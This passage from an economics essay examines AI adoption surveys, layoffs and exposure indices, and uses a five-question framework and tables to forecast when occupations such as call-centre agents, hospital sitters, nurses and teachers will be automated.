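The prices in the hospital example are invented, but surveys and payrolls record what employers have done with AI so far. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a quarter of American businesses used AI by autumn 2026. The figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which firms report every two weeks whether they used AI in any part of the business over that period.

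The table compares AI use across sectors in the two weeks to 3 May 2026. The figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and, for health care, from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Sector | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| Information, such as publishing and telecoms | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
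| Health care and social assistance | 20.2% |
| All businesses | 19.8% |
| Retail | about 14% |

Health care and social assistance includes nursing homes and childcare, yet its businesses are about as likely to use AI as the average firm. In the two weeks to 1 November, 25.3% of them used AI, compared with 25.0% of all businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

These rates are a poor measure of how much AI is used in care itself, because a nursing home counts as a user if one person in its office drafts letters with AI. Kent Applied, a consultancy, found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Health care workers also report less AI use at work than people in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026), which describes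 a Census survey of 6,277 employed adults. The gap was widest for generating ideas, followed by administration.

Estimates of AI adoption also depend on what is counted. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the workforce worked for an employer that used some kind of AI. Much of the difference arises because large firms adopt AI more often and employ most people. Only 12% of workers had used AI daily in the previous week.

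Few businesses say that AI has changed how many people they employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes survey answers the Census Bureau collected between November 2025 and early 2026. Among businesses using AI, 66% had it help with tasks without replacing any, and 2% had cut jobs because of it. About 10% had replaced at least one task that an employee used to do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. But employment tended to fall at firms that had put AI into more of their business functions or invested in changing their operations. Only about one in ten businesses the Bureau approached answered these questions.

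Announced layoffs have also been modest. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, in a country with about 160 million payroll jobs. Companies don't announce the jobs they leave unfilled, so the true effect is probably larger.

### Where the new jobs are

Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that since the end of 2023, employment in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and was approaching 14% to 15% of all jobs. At that size and pace, the sector accounts for between 42% and 60% of all net new jobs. Haver Analytics attributes the growth mostly to ageing populations and treatment backlogs.

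Job growth elsewhere has been weak. American payrolls rose by 885,000, or little more than half a percent, in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. They fell by 6,000 in November.

This is the pattern that cost disease predicts, but headcounts are poor evidence about automation while the number of patients is rising.

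Prices fit the pattern too. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found that output prices in the industries that use AI most grew about two percentage points a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023 than they would have without the link to AI use. Highfill and Samuels, both at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, don't claim that AI caused the slower growth, and it would be surprising if it had, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

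### Call centres

Call-centre agents spend their working day in live conversation, yet their employment is already falling. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who leave find other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

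Live conversation has not protected call-centre jobs, because callers don't want the conversation itself. Someone disputing a bill would rather have a two-minute call than a twenty-minute one, and would prefer a correct bill to either. Call centres provide a result that happens to take time, whereas in a therapy session or a night watch the time is part of the service.

The industry is still growing in some places. The Philippine trade association says its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*). Some of those jobs probably moved from richer countries. Low wages also delay the crossover. At the rates in the earlier £100-an-hour example, a country whose human agents cost a quarter as much reaches the crossover about seven years later.

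*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) describes how IKEA introduced a chatbot, Billie, in 2021. Within two years Billie was resolving about 47% of customer inquiries. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in roughly €1.3 billion, or about €150,000 per worker. Wong takes this as evidence that AI automates one kind of conversation and leaves another to people. But design advice could also be automated later, since advice over a video link consists of speech and images, and today's models handle both far better than Billie did.

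### What exposure indices measure

Exposure indices rank customer service among the most exposed occupations, along with much other office work. The index by Eloundou and colleagues uses much the same test as Mouchel and colleagues' index, whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but with human raters. Felten and colleagues instead compare the abilities an occupation requires with the abilities AI has. Neither index measures whether the customer needs somebody to be there.

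Wong tested how much these indices reflect dealing with people. Wong gave each of 746 American occupations a relational score by averaging ten ratings from the O\*NET database, including how important it is to care for others, resolve conflicts and notice how people react. Occupations with higher scores were more exposed to AI, which is surprising if human contact protects jobs.

This is because professional jobs tend to involve both working with people and difficult thinking, and the indices mostly measure the thinking. Wong built a separate score for cognitive complexity from fourteen other O\*NET ratings and held it constant. The table shows how many standard deviations an occupation's score on each index rises when its relational score rises by one standard deviation.

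| Index | Without the control | With cognitive complexity held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Felten and colleagues, AI in general | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Felten and colleagues, language models | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Frey and Osborne | −0.58 | −0.32 |

The first figure in the right-hand column is indistinguishable from zero, although it rises to 0.10 if Wong uses only the 664 occupations that the Felten indices also cover. The link remains stronger for the language-model index, perhaps because people persuade and instruct in words. Frey and Osborne built their index before language models and counted social skill as an obstacle to automation, so their scores fall as relational content rises.

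A forecaster who relies on the newer indices would therefore treat nurses and paralegals as similar if their jobs demand similar amounts of thinking. But a relational score isn't enough to identify the jobs likely to be automated late either, because it measures how much a job involves dealing with people, whether or not the customer values that contact. In Wong's data, customer service representatives are on the highly relational side, along with nurses and primary school teachers.

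### Whether some work is permanently human

Wong argues that some work will stay human however cheap computing becomes, because AI learns from records such as text, while some human skills come from living through situations. Wong calls these first-personal skills, such as a teacher noticing that a pupil has stopped trying, or a doctor drawing on years of giving people bad news. Records may describe such moments, but Wong holds that they don't contain the experience that produced the skill.

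The argument then depends on how far other knowledge can make up for this skill. Let *H* be the first-personal skill that goes into a task, *D* the skill that can be learned from records, and α the weight on *H*. A standard formula for the output of such a task is

*Y* = [α*H*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)*D*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ again measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose α is ½ and a person has one unit of each skill, so that *Y* is 1. In Wong's model the AI's *H* is always zero.

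- If σ is 2, the AI's output is *D*/4. An AI with four times a person's learned skill does the task equally well.
- If σ is ½, the AI's output is zero, whatever the value of *D*.

Wong calls tasks of the second sort the permanent human domain. As AI takes over all other tasks, spending shifts towards these and pay for first-personal skill rises. This is cost disease applied to a skill instead of an industry.

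The conclusion is sensitive to the assumption that the AI has no first-personal skill. If σ is still ½ but the AI has 60% of a person's first-personal skill, it can match the person with three times their learned skill. So the dispute is about whether machines can acquire a useful part of first-personal skill.

AI may be able to learn how to respond when pupils stop working. A camera can see a pupil's posture as well as a teacher can, and a company that runs millions of lessons can record which responses got pupils working again. An AI could learn from those records what to do next without knowing how the moment felt. In the Google and Eedi trial, tutors had to change the AI's pace when pupils wanted to leave, so it lacked some of this skill, but a later model could learn from those corrections.

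The experimental evidence Wong cites is thin. In 2023 researchers gave management consultants GPT-4 for a range of tasks, and those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer one task correctly. That task combined an interview with an executive and the company's internal data. The result covers only one task and a model that newer ones have long overtaken, and a model can read the record of an interview.

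*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a University of Geneva study in which language models scored 82% on tests of emotional intelligence and people averaged 56%. This result is compatible with Wong's view, because a written test measures knowledge that can be written down. Finding out whether knowledge that can't be written down matters would require trials with real pupils and patients.

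Economists also disagree about whether any work is permanently exempt from automation. Restrepo's model rules this out. Thompson and colleagues allow exceptions based on what audiences want, while Wong allows them based on what machines can learn.

Even if Wong is right, we can't yet use the theory to tell which jobs are safe, because Wong doesn't estimate α and σ for each occupation and gives only a range for the size of the permanent domain. A task that needs a person may also need very little of that person's time, as in Imas's example of a doctor who only delivers the diagnosis.

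### Five questions

A forecast for timed services needs to cover more than exposure. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Does the buyer want the time or the result? Callers like a shorter call, but nobody wants a shorter night of watching.
2. Can a machine supply the hour now? Waymo's cars drive passengers without a driver, while Figure's household robots completed only 56% of chores in unfamiliar homes.
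3. Can one worker cover many customers? A camera technician at Gaylord, the Connecticut hospital, watches up to twelve patients.
4. Do buyers pay more for a person? Readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment rated a story lower when they knew AI had written it, but offered the same money to finish it.
5. Does a rule or payer require a person? English nurseries must have one adult for every three children under two.

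The table gives short answers for twelve occupations. Some of the answers are judgements because nobody has good data, especially on what buyers would pay to have a person do the work.

| Occupation | Time or result | Machine now | Many customers per worker | More for a person | Rule or payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agent | Result | Yes, for routine calls | Yes, in text chat | Some, for difficult calls | Rarely |
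| Taxi driver | Result | Yes, in mapped cities | Yes, about 43 cars per remote assistant | No | Safety driver in some places |
| Hospital sitter | Time | Cameras, with an observer | Yes, up to 12 | Hospitals rarely do | Rarely |
| Security guard | Time | Cameras and alarms, with an observer | Yes, for watching | Some, to deter intruders | Some insurers and contracts |
| Tutor | Both | Yes, by text | Yes, if checking an AI's messages | Some parents | No |
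| Psychotherapist | Both | Yes, for milder problems | Yes, in groups | Many | Several US states |
| Teacher | Both | Explains, but can't run a classroom | Already a whole class | Most | Yes |
| Hairdresser | Result | No | Rarely | Many | Licences |
| Nurse | Both | Only for notes and some watching | Not for bodily care | Most | Ratios in California and elsewhere |
| Childcare worker | Time | No | A few children | Most | Ratios |
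| Home care aide | Both | No | No | Unclear | Payers fund hours of care |
| Live musician | Time | Recordings | Any audience | Yes | No |

Based on these answers, an occupation is late if no machine can supply the hour of service and machines don't let one worker serve many more customers than now. Otherwise, it is middle if many buyers insist on a person, or if rules or payers require one, and early if not. Technical ability matters most because, in the £100 example, even a buyer who would pay 50% more for a person switched only two years later.

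An occupation counts as early if machines will probably halve its worker-hours per customer-hour in rich countries by about 2032, middle if this will probably happen by about 2040, and late if it will probably happen after that or never. These dates are rough judgements. Reorganisation differs from displacement in that people still do the work, but each covers more customers or spends the time differently.

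| Occupation | Placing | Likelier outcome | Finding that would change the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agent | Early | Displacement | Employment levels off while AI answers a growing share of calls |
| Taxi driver | Early in large cities, middle elsewhere | Displacement | Remote and service staff per ride stop falling as fleets grow |
| Hospital sitter | Early | Reorganisation, with few sitters left in the room | A randomised trial finds more injuries with cameras |
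| Security guard | Middle | Reorganisation | Insurers accept sites with no guard present (earlier) |
| Tutor | Early | Displacement online, reorganisation in person | Paying families offered a good AI tutor keep their human one |
| Psychotherapist | Middle | Reorganisation | Patients who now pay for therapy switch in large numbers (earlier) |
| Teacher | Late | Reorganisation | Schools double class sizes with AI tutors and results hold up |
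| Hairdresser | Late | Little change | A robot cuts the hair of ordinary customers safely |
| Nurse | Late | Reorganisation | Robots turn and wash patients on ordinary wards without a nurse |
| Childcare worker | Late | Reorganisation | A government counts monitoring equipment towards staffing ratios |
| Home care aide | Late | Reorganisation | A robot manages a client's whole morning for months without help |
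| Live musician | Late | Reorganisation, with larger audiences | Concertgoers pay as much to see artificial performers |

Whether buyers want a worker's time is a poor guide to when the occupation will be automated. Hospital sitters sell only their time and are likely to be automated early, while childcare workers also sell time but are likely to be automated late. Hairdressers are likely to be late too, even though a faster haircut is no worse. What buyers want has more effect on how the work changes than on when. If they want a result, a machine can shorten the service as well as perform it. Call-centre work, for example, shrinks because machines handle some calls and shorten others.

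Live musicians are an exception to the rule. Recordings have been good enough for a century and no law protects concerts, so the rule would put musicians in the middle at the latest. But the customers who were content with recordings switched to them long ago, as when cinemas replaced their musicians with recorded sound. Most people who still buy concert tickets want to see somebody play, and there is little reason to expect them to switch soon.

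Placing call centres early assumes that job losses will accelerate sharply. At the pace of decline since the end of 2023, it would take about 35 years for half of the world's call-centre jobs to disappear. Two reasons to expect a faster decline are that the same software can serve every company, so there is no fleet to build, and that employment was still growing until three years ago.

How soon taxi driving is automated depends on the number of driverless cars. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would replace about 31,000 full-time drivers. If the fleet then doubled every year, it would do the work of about half a million drivers by the end of 2031, enough to transform the large American cities. Doubling is far from assured, since Waymo's rides grew by only about a quarter between February and October 2026.

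One observer can watch many guarded sites by camera, just as one can replace several sitters by watching hospital patients remotely. After an alarm, nurses on the ward can reach a falling patient in seconds, but an empty warehouse has nobody on site, so the operator must send someone. Owners who can wait ten minutes for help will give up their guards sooner than those who need it faster.

Tutors and therapists both mostly talk, but the table places therapists later because some states ban AI therapy, while no law restricts AI tutoring, and because more is at stake when a conversation with a patient goes wrong. The bans do little to stop people using general chatbots, however, so therapists could lose clients sooner than the table suggests.

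The forecasts that hairdressers, nurses, childcare workers and home care aides will be automated late largely depend on the same assumption, that robots will be slow to learn to work safely with their hands on or near people. If robots improve much faster than expected, all four forecasts will be wrong. Home care aides and hairdressers would then probably be automated first, because few rules require a person and serving one customer at a time makes the work expensive. Nurses and childcare workers would probably come later because they are covered by staffing ratios, and childcare was near the top of the jobs that the public in the Harvard survey would reserve for people.

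Automating teaching depends less on robots. A machine can explain fractions, but a school also has to keep each class of thirty children safe, occupied and mostly working until the afternoon. AI could greatly change what happens in those hours without reducing the number of adults. Education businesses are among those that expect AI use to rise fastest, by five or six percentage points in six months, according to EIG, an American think tank.

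### Official projections and surveys

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034, published in August 2025, match most of the extremes of this ranking. The Bureau expected total employment to grow by about 3%, the number of home health and personal care aides to grow by 17%, and the number of registered nurses to grow by 5%, but the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5%. According to Haver Analytics, the Bureau expects health care and social assistance to provide most new American jobs.

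These projections count jobs, so they reflect demand as well as technology. The Bureau also expected slightly fewer childcare workers and primary school teachers, although the table places both late. The falling number of children is enough to explain those declines.

The projected 5% fall in customer service jobs over ten years looks too small. According to Broady and colleagues, the number of American customer service representatives fell by 7% in just the five years from 2019 to 2024.

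Employers expect AI to have little effect on employment soon. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

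Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), far more than the executives forecast. At the pace the executives expect, that would take almost 40 years. The economists also found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so a few years with few layoffs may reveal little about later ones. If they are right, call centres could lose a large share of their jobs in a single recession. Sitters' jobs are more likely to disappear gradually, as hospitals buy cameras.

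AI researchers' forecasts of when automation will happen depend heavily on the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, but a 50% chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable only by 2116.

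The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task can do every job. The gap may arise because people considering a whole job think of the parts that are hard to automate, such as a childminder's presence, which a list of tasks leaves out. The survey predates most of the progress of the past three years, including AI proofs of famous conjectures, so its dates for intellectual work are probably too late.

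### How earlier rankings turned out

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the best-known ranking of automation risk. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations and put about 47% of jobs at high risk. Broady and colleagues checked how 70 of those occupations had fared by 2024. They used only occupations near the top or bottom of a newer ranking of how useful Microsoft's Copilot is for the work, so the check leaves out most occupations, including nursing and taxi driving.

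| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–2024 | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.70 or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.30 to 0.69) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (below 0.30) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk group did best, as the ranking implied, but the high-risk group did better than the moderate one. This is because these are simple averages, in which a tiny occupation counts as much as a huge one, and the number of fashion and other models, who are in the high-risk group, rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group fell by about 6%, the same as the moderate group.

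The ranking predicted job losses well for people who handle calls. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 0.99 probability of automation, and their number halved. Switchboard operators, at 0.96, fell by 47%. Generative AI can't have caused much of this, because it was new and few companies used it for calls before 2024. Customer service representatives, at only 0.55, fell by 7%.

The Copilot ranking has done worse so far. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1% in those where it was least useful. Broady and colleagues suggest that AI helped workers more than it replaced them in those years. But the period is a poor test because it includes a pandemic, and employment in the most exposed group had begun to fall by 2024.

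Frey and Osborne's scores broadly match the five questions at the extremes, with taxi drivers at 0.89, security guards at 0.84 and registered nurses below 0.01. The scores and the questions differ on home care, where Frey and Osborne gave personal care aides 0.74 but home health aides 0.39, although both jobs consist largely of helping frail people wash, dress and eat. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts them as one occupation and expects it to grow quickly.

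Headcounts are a weak test of any ranking of occupations by how late they will be automated, as massage therapists show. They sell time, work with their hands on one person at a time, and received almost the lowest possible score for Copilot's usefulness. Their number still fell by 10% between 2019 and 2024, while their pay rose by 34%, and no machine took over their work. The pandemic may have closed practices, or therapists may have left for other jobs. Either would make massages scarcer and more expensive without changing how much labor each one takes.
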